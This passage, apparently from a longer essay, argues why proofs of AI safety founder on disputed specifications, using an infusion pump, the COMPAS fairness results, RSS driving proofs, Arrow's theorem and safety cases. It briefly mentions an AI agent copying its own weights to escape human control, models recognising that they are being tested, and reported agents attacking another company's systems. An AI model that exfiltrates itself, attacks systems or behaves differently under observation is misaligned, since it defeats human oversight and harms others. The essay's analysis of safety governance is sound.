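The theorem does not apply to a few definitions of safety. If safety also depends on who controls a system, two programs that behave identically could differ in safety, so the property is no longer semantic. But if the controller is fixed and safety then depends on behaviour, the theorem applies again. A definition can also be so strict that no program meets it. Yao describes how this could happen if a definition counts as unsafe whatever any stakeholder considers unsafe. With enough stakeholders, every possible action may be forbidden. The property is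 then trivial, and a checker can decide it correctly by printing "unsafe" for every program.

The limit on testing also holds under most definitions of "safe". If a single untested input can make a system unsafe, no finite set of test results can prove that it is safe. The results about computing time hold under many definitions, but not all, because some requirements are easy to check.

Panigrahy and Sharan's result does not hold if "safe" means that a system causes no serious harm. A system could then guess wrongly about whether the program G stops and still be safe. Yao's claim that safe systems are rare fails if many different ways of behaving count as safe.

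None of these theorems shows that every proof of safety for an advanced AI system must fail. Anyone who claimed otherwise would, like Clinician A, have a correct theorem and a definition that competent judges dispute. The central argument, that nobody can *at present* prove a general-purpose system safe, relies instead on disagreement about specifications. People might one day resolve that disagreement, whereas no future discovery will produce a test that works for every program.

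## Proving only what all sides accept

Engineers may be able to find a property that every side already accepts and prove that a system has it, without resolving the rest of the dispute about what "safe" means. If this worked for a general-purpose AI system, premise 3 of the central argument would be false for that system, because nobody would dispute the specification.

### Two kinds of common ground

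Suppose a dispute has k parties, and party i holds that a system is safe exactly when it satisfies the specification φᵢ. "What everyone accepts" could then mean either of two things:

- The strict target is that the system satisfies φ₁ and φ₂ and so on up to φₖ. Every party calls a system that meets it safe.
- The lenient target is that the system satisfies φ₁ or φ₂ or at least one of the others. Every party calls a system that misses it unsafe.

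A proof of the strict target can be a proof of safety even by the competent-judges standard. Each party i only has to believe that whatever satisfies φᵢ is safe, which is already its view, so the parties can still disagree about everything else.

A proof of the lenient target establishes much less. It shows that at least one party does not judge the system unsafe, though every other party may. The lenient target is more useful when a system fails it, because the failure proves that the system is unsafe by every party's definition.

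Few people have a specification as exact as φᵢ, but the strict target doesn't require one. Each party only needs to name a condition that they would accept as sufficient for safety, even if they think other systems could be safe without meeting it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications of this kind. Engineers could look for one that implies every φᵢ, and prove only that the system meets it.

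### The pump again

A patient in pain needs a rate of 3. Clinician A wants the rate to be at most 4, and Clinician B wants it to be at least 3 and at most 4. Any rate from 3 to 4 satisfies both.

The original filter, min(r, 4), doesn't guarantee such a rate, because the controller might propose 1. But the engineers can replace it with min(max(r, n), 4), where n is the patient's need and max(r, n) is the larger of r and n. The proof is again short. If n is at most 4, then both max(r, n) and 4 are at least n, so the smaller of them is at least n and at most 4. The pump therefore meets the strict target whatever the controller proposes.

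The new filter needs a value for n, which the old one didn't. Somebody must estimate the need of a patient who may be too ill to speak, and an anaesthetist might doubt the estimate. To remove the dispute about whether φ captures safety, the engineers have relied on a new factual claim about the patient. They can allow for some error. If the staff know only that n is between 2.5 and 3.8, the filter can use 3.8 and satisfy both clinicians. If n might be as high as 4.5, no setting is sure to work.

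In this example, the lenient target is A's specification and the strict target is B's, since B also accepts A's limit. When one party's demands include the other's, proving what everyone accepts means meeting all of the stricter party's demands. A loses nothing by this here, but it could lose a lot if B's extra demands made the pump slow or expensive.

Now suppose the patient needs 5. B can't have both the limit of 4 and adequate pain relief. Suppose B gives up the limit for this patient, who has taken similar drugs for years and tolerates them well, and A doesn't. B now calls the pump safe if the rate is at least 5. (B would presumably want some higher limit too, but it makes no difference to what follows.)

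| Rate | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 4.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 6 | Unsafe | Safe |

No rate meets the strict target. The lenient target excludes only the rates between 4 and 5, so it allows a rate of 0, which would leave the patient in agony.

It also excludes the rates A and B would reach if they split the difference. A would probably prefer 4.5 to 6, and B would probably prefer it to 3, so 4.5 might be a sensible compromise. But a yes-or-no specification doesn't record how bad a violation is, so a rate that both clinicians find slightly wrong counts as worse than a rate that horrifies only one of them.

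The lenient target has another problem when a system runs for a long time. Suppose the pump alternates between 3 and 6 every hour. One clinician is satisfied in each hour, but neither is satisfied over the whole day, because A objects to the hours at 6 and B to the hours at 3. Engineers who want to exclude what both clinicians reject must therefore prove that the rate is always at most 4 or that it is always at least 5. Proving that one or the other holds at every moment isn't enough. The strict target doesn't have this problem, because a pump that satisfies both clinicians at every moment satisfies each of them throughout.

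### A proved conflict over risk scores

The clinicians' requirements conflict for only some patients. The two definitions of fairness in the dispute over COMPAS, the risk-scoring program, conflict in almost any realistic population.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports how many defendants in Broward County, Florida, were arrested again within two years. The journalists counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

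| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |

Four rates summarise each column:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffended. It was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.
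- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of those with higher-risk scores who reoffended. It was 63% and 59%.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who reoffended who had received low scores. It was 28% and 48%.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who did not reoffend who had received higher-risk scores. It was 45% and 23%.

Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, defended it by pointing to the similar PPVs, while ProPublica objected to the different error rates, FPR and FNR. In a reply to the company, ProPublica said the disagreement came from whose point of view one takes. A judge who sees a higher-risk score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, which is the PPV. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to mark him as dangerous, which is the FPR.

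Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these rates constrain each other. Take a group of N people. Np of them reoffend, and the program gives higher-risk scores to Np(1 − FNR) of those. These are the true positives. Among everyone with a higher-risk score, the ratio of people who don't reoffend to people who do is (1 − PPV)/PPV. The number of false positives is therefore

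Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The group contains N(1 − p) people who don't reoffend, and dividing by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For the black defendants in the table, this is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or about 45%, as it should be.

Suppose a better program had a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. Then (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in both. If half of one group reoffends, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the false positive rate is 20%. If a quarter of the other group reoffends, p/(1 − p) is ⅓ and the false positive rate is about 6.7%. A non-reoffender in the first group is therefore three times as likely to get a higher-risk score, even though the program's PPV and FNR are the same in both groups.

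A programmer can avoid the conflict if the base rates are equal, or if everyone with a higher-risk score reoffends. The programmer could also give everyone a low score. The error rates would then be equal, with no false positives and a false negative rate of 100%, but the scores would be useless to a judge.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their first condition is that 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that the average score of those who reoffend is the same in both groups, and the third is that the average score of those who don't is also the same. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even satisfying them approximately requires nearly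 perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

Here the strict target cannot be met, and the lenient one is almost worthless. COMPAS met the lenient target because it roughly satisfied Northpointe's definition of fairness. A proof of that would have certified the same program that ProPublica criticized.

Some of the argument about COMPAS was over correctable mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports an error in how the journalists assembled their data. The error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Correcting it would therefore have left the two sides with nearly the same difference in error rates to argue about.

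The theorems don't show which side was right. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend how to resolve such conflicts, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. But the theorems do show that a cleverer program wouldn't satisfy everybody, which is valuable to know in a dispute about values.

### Weighting the specifications

When no system can satisfy every party, engineers might give each specification a weight and limit the average risk. The Guaranteed Safe AI framework allows for this by letting a guarantee use a probability distribution over specifications. Let wᵢ be the weight of φᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let qᵢ be the probability that the system violates φᵢ. The weighted risk is

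w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₖqₖ.

Here is an example with three specifications and two sets of weights:

| Specification | Probability of violation | Weight in set X | Weight in set Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| φ₂ | 1% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| φ₃ | 20% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Weighted risk | | 2.36% | about 0.6% |

If the limit is 1%, the system fails with the weights in set X and passes with those in set Y, although the system and every proof about it are the same. If φ₁ keeps twice the weight of φ₂, the verdict changes when the weight of φ₃ is about 3%. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether a view of safety they reject deserves a weight of 2% or 4%.

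How worrying this is depends on what the weights mean. Suppose φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ reflect three hypotheses about how a drug affects breathing, and a pharmacologist weights each by the probability that it is correct. Then 2.36% is an ordinary probability of harm, and a good trial would improve the estimate.

If the weights instead measure how much three groups of people count, none of the groups believes the risk is 2.36%. By their own standards, the first group faces a risk of 0.1% and the third a risk of 20%. The third group could also have so little weight that the limit doesn't protect it at all. With a weight of 0.005, φ₃ could be certain to be violated and this would add only half a percentage point to the total.

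A weighted average also treats every violation as equally bad, so an hour of untreated pain counts as much as a fatal overdose. Engineers could multiply each term by the severity of the harm, but A and B disagree about severity too. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have the same difficulty. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that people should often weigh rival moral theories by how likely they are to be true, but they devote much of the book to cases where the theories share no scale for comparing wrongs.

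### Limiting the worst case

Engineers can avoid choosing weights by applying the limit to each specification separately. In the example, the highest violation probability is 20%, so the system fails a 1% limit regardless of what anyone thinks of φ₃.

This is roughly the strict target with a small allowance for error. The allowance can grow with the number of specifications. If three specifications each have at most a 1% chance of violation, the chance that the system violates at least one could be as high as 3%. To keep the total to at most 1%, the engineers would have to set each limit at a third of a percent.

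The main attraction of the worst-case rule, and its main fault, is that it gives every party a veto. Nobody can quietly approve the system by lowering a weight from 0.1 to 0.01. But if φ₃ requires that the pump's display never turn blue, one eccentric person can block a pump that everyone else wants. Someone then has to decide whether φ₃ belongs on the list. Dropping it has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and the system would then pass because the worst remaining probability is exactly 1%. So the verdict depends on whose requirements are on the list under the worst-case rule, and on weights that nobody knows how to choose under the weighted rule. Who should decide the list or the weights is a question about procedure.

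The two rules are also useful for different things. A hospital choosing between two imperfect pumps can use a weighted average to compare them. For the patient who needs a rate of 5, the worst-case rule rejects every rate, including 0, so it doesn't help the nurse choose one.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Political philosophers have long studied how people with incompatible beliefs can share rules. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy can remain stable when its citizens will never all hold the same religious or moral doctrine. He hoped that citizens could each find reasons within their own doctrine to support the same conception of justice for their main political and economic institutions.

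He distinguished this from a mere modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while it suits everyone's interests. A minimum rate of 2 that A and B accepted just to end a long meeting would be a truce. In an overlapping consensus, each side believes in what it accepts. For example, a security officer may want an AI agent never to copy its own weights out of a company's data centre because thieves could sell them. A researcher who fears that the agent might escape human control may want the same thing. Both could accept a specification that forbids the copying, and both would benefit from a proof that the system satisfies it.

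Rawls also thought that justification "is addressed to others who disagree with us", and so must begin from premises that both sides accept. The reason for letting a serious dispute defeat a proof is similar. But he thought that an overlapping consensus is often obviously impossible, at least until people change some firmly held beliefs.

Rawls looked for agreement on general principles, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, looked for it mostly in particular cases. He observed that judges who would never agree on a theory of justice often agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow reason for it. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. People who want to protect endangered species may do so out of duty to nature, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine, and they can support the same law without settling which reason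 is right. Sunstein thought such agreements also make losing easier to bear. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has officially rejected their deepest beliefs.

A narrow specification is much like the low-level rules Sunstein had in mind. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without a theory of punishment, and they can accept "the rate never exceeds 4" without a theory of safety. This is probably why people find it much easier to agree on specifications for firewalls and pumps than on a definition of safe AI.

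But judges decide the case in front of them and can think again when a different one comes along. A theorem covers every case the model allows, including cases nobody has discussed. Suppose A and B agree that 3.5 was the right rate for each of the last fifty patients, A because 3.5 is below 4 and B because none of the patients needed more. The next patient needs 5. If the specification covers her, the engineers need to know in advance what the pump should do, and A and B will give different answers.

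Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Engineers can do the same by restricting the theorem to patients who need at most 4. Both clinicians would accept that theorem, but nurses would need another way to treat everyone else.

Another of Sunstein's examples is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for US federal courts. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, so they based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. A hospital could do the same with its old records of infusion rates. But Sunstein warns that agreement does not guarantee a good result, and that the commission may have built past ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines. If the hospital has undertreated pain for years, B will object to its averages.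 There is also much less past practice to copy for general-purpose AI.

### Is catastrophe an undisputed core?

People who disagree about bias, privacy and offensive language might still agree that an AI system should never cause a catastrophe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people can worry about human extinction and also about surveillance or unfair decisions. In the terms used above, a catastrophe violates every party's specification, so a proof that a system can't cause one would establish something like the lenient target.

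Stated in ordinary words, the requirement is about as widely accepted as any moral claim. Even the philosopher David Benatar, who argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that it would be better if humanity died out, wanted people to stop having children, not to be killed.

Disagreement over how many casualties make a catastrophe isn't a serious obstacle either. A 2025 California law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risk partly by an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed that year used 100. A developer who proved that its system could never contribute to an incident above the lower number would rule out such incidents under both definitions.

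People who agree on the wording of a rule can still disagree about how to apply it. The California law is about models that "materially contribute" to such an incident. Suppose a user asks a model how a strain of flu became more transmissible, and the model explains. One virologist may think the answer is textbook biology that helps people who work on vaccines. Another may think it saves a terrorist an important step. Both accept that the model must not materially contribute to mass deaths, but they disagree about whether this answer does.

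Sunstein describes many agreements of this kind. People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and legislators agree that a regulation should provide "a margin of safety" and leave officials to define it. Such vagueness is often useful in politics because it allows a law to pass. But an engineer who wants to prove something has to replace "a margin of safety" with a number, and the legislators may have agreed on the phrase because they couldn't agree on a number.

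The phrase "an incident" also leaves out gradual loss of control. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any dramatic event, as governments and companies hand over one decision after another to AI systems. A specification about incidents could hold throughout this process. Some informed people would call the result a catastrophe, while others would call it progress, or at least something voters had chosen.

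People also disagree about how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Nobody can prove that the risk from a useful general-purpose system is zero, so the specification has to set a limit on it. Two people who agree about what a catastrophe is and how bad it would be could still disagree about that limit. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases that kill millions of people a year will probably accept a higher limit than someone who expects it to improve advertising.

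So the parties agree in ordinary language that a safe system must not cause a catastrophe, but they agree much less on how to specify that formally. Proving only what all sides accept is still worth pursuing, because parties can sometimes agree on something they can check. Dalrymple and colleagues compare proofs about AI to the verification of nuclear treaties, which lets governments cooperate with very little trust. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia each accepted a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. They had very different ideas about who threatened whom, and the treaty did not try to define "threat". It also counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many. Both governments knew that the official count could be lower than the number of weapons available for use, but they accepted this count because inspectors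 could check it. AI companies and governments might likewise agree on an imperfect specification that they can check, and a proof that a system satisfied it could be very useful even if it didn't prove the system safe.

### What a narrow core leaves out

Someone whose main concern is outside the agreed core may reasonably complain that the core protects other people. A proof that a medical AI system can't cause a catastrophe does nothing for a patient whom the system undertreats because of her race. If a regulator calls the system "proved safe", she may also find it harder to get anyone to listen.

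This complaint is strongest when the core replaces the rest of the specification, which it needn't do. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a self-driving car with a long list of rules for the conditions its designers planned for, and a smaller core specification for everything else. In heavy snow that the designers hadn't planned for, the car might have to stop following the rules about comfort and efficiency, but it would still have to avoid hitting anyone. On an ordinary day, it would have to follow the full list. Describing the theorem by its content would also help, because "proved never to exceed 4 units an hour" doesn't suggest to a patient that someone has dealt with her pain.

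### Doing nothing can also be unsafe

Not using a system that nobody can prove satisfies every party is cautious only if every party accepts doing without it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. Unplugging the pump is no better for the patient who needs a rate of 5. A would call the resulting rate of 0 safe, but B would not.

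Abandoning an algorithm doesn't necessarily end a conflict between values either. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to risk scores that people produce. A court that stopped using COMPAS and asked its judges to estimate each defendant's risk would still violate one of the three fairness conditions, unless the judges predicted perfectly or the base rates were equal.

A rule that forbids any system until all sides call it safe therefore favours people who are content with the present arrangements. It is often fairer to ask each side to compare the system with whatever it would replace. Suppose nurses now adjust the infusion rates by hand, and in a typical year 10 patients at the hospital receive an overdose and 200 spend hours in pain. With the pump, the numbers would be 2 and 150. B might still refuse to call the pump safe, but A and B could agree, without sharing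 a definition of safety, that it is safer than the nurses' adjustments.

This works only because the pump does better by both clinicians' standards. If it reduced overdoses from 10 to 2 but increased the number of patients in pain from 200 to 300, A would want to install it and B would not, and the hospital would have to decide between them.

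## Letting a procedure decide what "safe" means

If A and B can't agree on what the pump must do, the hospital can appoint a committee to write the specification, and the engineers can prove that the pump satisfies it. Governments settle many disputes about risk this way, such as how fast people may drive and how much lead drinking water may contain. The argument for doing the same with AI goes roughly like this:

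1. An accepted body or procedure chose the specification φ.
2. The system satisfies φ.
3. The people who disagree about φ accept the procedure.
4. So they should all treat the system as safe.

Anyone can look up whether the committee chose φ, and engineers can sometimes establish that the system satisfies it. Premise 3 is the weakest, partly because "accept" is ambiguous. B might accept that the committee is entitled to decide what happens on the ward, much as people accept an election their side lost. B would then connect the pump while still believing it leaves some patients in needless pain. Or B might think the committee knows more about safety, and defer to its judgement.

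Only deference gives B a reason to believe the adequacy premise. If B just goes along with the decision, the hospital can use the pump, but nobody has proved to B that it is safe. The engineers can honestly offer B only a conditional guarantee that the pump satisfies the specification the committee adopted if their assumptions about the pump hold.

### Careful driving as a formula

Self-driving cars provide a well-developed example. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a mathematical definition of careful driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and wanted the industry and its regulators to adopt the definition.

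They preferred proof to road testing because testing would take too long. Human driving causes about one fatality per million hours, and they thought the public would want machines to be a thousand times better. Showing this on the road would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the testing whenever they changed the planning software. They thought simulation wouldn't help much, because a simulator that matched reality for one version of the software might not match it when the next version made a strange manoeuvre.

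No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore tried to prove that a car never *causes* an accident. They started from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Courts work out what is reasonable one case at a time, but software needs a formula. RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

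- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't assume that others will give you the right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is poor.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Some attempts to formalise these rules are mistaken. For example, a formula that blames the rear car for every collision with the car in front gives the wrong answer when the front car rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind. Nobody would defend the formula after hearing about that case. People are more likely to disagree about the numbers.

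### The minimum following distance

To avoid hitting the car in front, a driver has to leave enough room to stop if that car suddenly brakes. Let the rear car's speed be v_r and the front car's v_f. RSS assumes that the front car brakes at b_f or less. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_r or more, where b_r is lower than b_f.

A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). In the worst case, the front car therefore travels v_f²/(2b_f) before it stops.

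While the rear car is responding, it travels v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then travels another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) while braking. The gap between the cars must cover the difference between the two totals:

d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Nobody has to check every moment in between. The front car brakes harder, so once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on and the gap only shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

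Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.4 metres while responding and 124.0 metres while braking, and the front car travels 56.3 metres, so the minimum gap is about 83 metres.

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then start braking within time ρ and continue until the danger has passed or it has stopped. By the definition of d, it can't hit the front car while doing this. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so the rear car never hits the front car, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_f.

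*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version of this result. It uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems in which software controls continuous motion, to prove that cars following the model never collide along the direction of the lane. A tool chain then turns the verified model into Python code and compares its behaviour with that of simulated cars.

### Who chooses the numbers?

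The proof holds for any value of b_f, but the gap depends heavily on the value chosen. The table keeps the other numbers in the example fixed. Its estimates of how many cars a lane can carry assume that each car is 5 metres long.

| Front car's hardest braking | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 64 m | about 1,560 |
| 8 m/s² | 83 m | about 1,230 |
| No limit (it could stop instantly) | 139 m | about 750 |

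Choosing 6 gets more cars on the road, but if the front car then brakes at 8, the rear car could, in the worst case, hit it at about 44 km/h. Allowing for an instant stop removes that risk, but the road then carries fewer than half as many cars, and other drivers would probably keep moving into the gap.

The other numbers also affect the gap. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the 83-metre gap falls to 42 metres. That assumption may be reasonable for a good robotic car on a dry road, but not on ice.

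Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these numbers, because the numbers determine what drivers may assume about each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about the line in RSS between assertive driving, which is acceptable, and aggressive driving, which isn't. Where that line falls depends on what a society accepts, so two countries could set different numbers without either being wrong.

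In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a step towards a common procedure. Intel, which owned Mobileye, led the working group, and other car and technology companies took part. The standard lists assumptions about other road users that a model of safe driving must include, such as how hard the car in front might brake. The companies could agree on this list while leaving manufacturers and regulators to set the values.

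### Criticism of the driving model

The most obvious objection is that real roads are messier than the model. A car may misjudge how slippery the road is or where the lanes go. Pedestrians are even harder to account for. RSS has rules about them, including that cars must yield to them on residential streets, but its guarantee still depends on assumptions about how they move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that there will be no accidents if all road users keep to the assumptions and respond properly, but a child chasing a ball may not do so. The guarantee in *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to help human drivers brake in time, also assumes that everyone complies.

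Defenders reply that engineers already handle worn brakes and wet roads by measuring failure rates and leaving margins, and that researchers have refined the model. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites extensions for uncertain perception and a study that calibrated the model against records of ordinary driving. These are good replies to the objection that the car and the road may not match the model.

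The other reply is that critics ask for too much. If a car is safe only when nobody near it can ever get hurt, it would have to control everyone else to be safe. RSS guarantees that the car behaves responsibly, which is all we ask of a human driver. I would say instead that it is all a court asks of a driver when it assigns blame.

A parent whose child ran into the road may agree that the car was not to blame and still deny that it was safe. Replacing "safe" with "not responsible for the accident" makes the proof possible, but it is the step critics are most likely to reject.

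### Voting on a specification

If regulators are to choose the specification, they need a way to take account of what different people want. Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that formal safety specifications suit democratic oversight. People can read an explicit specification and object to it, whereas companies often keep a chatbot's instructions secret. But people may still disagree after discussing a specification, and then somebody has to combine their views.

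Suppose the hospital's committee has three members (A, B and a manager) and three options. "Limit only" keeps the rate at or below 4. "Limit and minimum" also gives patients in pain the rate they need. "Alarm only" allows any rate but sounds an alarm above 4. The manager wants to save money, and the minimum is expensive because someone must keep estimating what each patient needs.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B | Manager |
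|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Limit only | Limit and minimum | Alarm only |
| Second choice | Limit and minimum | Alarm only | Limit only |
| Third choice | Alarm only | Limit only | Limit and minimum |

A and the manager prefer "limit only" to "limit and minimum". A and B prefer "limit and minimum" to "alarm only". B and the manager prefer "alarm only" to "limit only". Whatever the committee chooses, a majority would prefer another option. If the committee votes on two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the specification.

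The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is not just a defect of majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, each of whom ranks all the options, possibly with ties. A rule turns their rankings into a group ranking. Arrow's theorem, in the form he gave in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, is that no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

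- For every possible combination of individual rankings, the rule produces a group ranking that compares every pair of options and contains no cycles. (More exactly, if the group ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it ranks x at least as high as z.)
- If every voter strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- How the group ranks x against y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.
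- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the group's, whatever the others think.

Majority voting fails here because it produces a cycle. The committee could avoid cycles by awarding points for each position in a ranking, but then a member who changes their mind only about the alarm can reverse the group's ranking of the other two options.

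Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for ranking the options meets all these conditions for every possible set of opinions. This doesn't rule out choosing a specification democratically, because real opinions are often easier to combine. A committee with an odd number of members can safely use majority voting if it only has to choose a limit and each member prefers limits closer to their own favourite. With favourites of 3, 4 and 6, the middle value, 4, beats any other limit. The choice of b_f for self-driving cars might work like this.

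A specification with several clauses creates another difficulty. Suppose three committee members vote on each clause separately:

| | The rate never exceeds 4 | Everyone on the pump gets the rate they need | The pump treats patients who need 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each member's view is consistent, but no pump can satisfy all three clauses that the majority adopted. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general theorem about this problem in 2002. Formal verification helps a little, because a tool could show the committee that its clauses conflict, but the committee would still have to decide which one to drop.

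Developers often train AI systems on the judgements of people who disagree. "Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback" (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that developers should use the theory of collective choice to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Otherwise, the training method will combine the answers in a way that nobody chose.

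Later that year, Luise Ge and colleagues studied common methods that fit a simple scoring formula to people's comparisons of answers. They showed in "Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" that these methods can score an answer above one that everyone prefers, which violates the least controversial of Arrow's conditions.

Developers have also tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the rules that had broad support. The rules were in ordinary language, so someone would still have to formalise them before anyone could prove that a system followed them. The organisers, rather than the voters, chose to ask only Americans and set how much support a rule needed.

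### Safety cases

Regulators in several industries use safety cases, which don't depend on voting. A developer writes the case, and an assessor decides whether it is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

A safety case for the pump might begin with the claim that it is acceptably safe for adults on a particular ward who are recovering from surgery. Narrower claims would support this one, each backed by evidence. The two-line proof and some flow measurements would support the claim that the rate never exceeds 4. A clinical trial might show that a rate of 4 doesn't stop these patients from breathing, and pain records might show that they get enough relief. B can object to any part of the argument, including the step from the narrower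 claims to "acceptably safe".

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that developers could make about advanced AI. A developer might argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, or that it could cause one but can be trusted not to. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned people's trust. Formal proofs would probably be most useful in arguments about controls such as the pump's filter.

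Safety cases can go badly wrong. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, had failed to stop this. The usual lesson is that people writing a safety case should look for reasons the system might be unsafe, and not just collect evidence for the answer they expect.

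In "Assurance 2.0" (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want developers to search for objections, which they call defeaters, and record how they dealt with each one. An assurance argument succeeds only if its justification is "indefeasible", meaning that the developers and assessors have searched thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible new doubt would overturn the conclusion.

This demand resembles the competent-judges criterion, under which a serious dispute about a premise defeats a proof. Both set aside general scepticism and count objections that people would raise if they examined the argument. But Bloomfield and Rushby allow doubts to remain if they are too minor to change the decision. A pharmacologist's small doubt about the flow sensor would defeat a proof that relied on the sensor, but needn't defeat a safety case with a large margin.

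The two standards can also give different results when people dispute what "safe" means. Clinician A could write an excellent safety case for the claim that the rate never exceeds 4, and it's possible that no new discovery would ever overturn it. B objects that this is the wrong claim. Whether A's case passes can then depend as much on the assessor's instructions as on the assessor's competence. If the assessor treats B's objection as a credible doubt, the case fails to show that the pump is safe. If the hospital has told the assessor to take the claim as given, the case passes, and B's objection may never appear in it.

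### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" on 29 September 2026, after its agents had attacked another company's systems that summer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for completing tasks, but not the model's later use inside or outside the company. The guidelines recommend, for example, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

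The guidelines call for written dissents that anticipate how a training run could go wrong, and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to approve isn't concentrated at one level of management. He thinks the full list would be a big improvement, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

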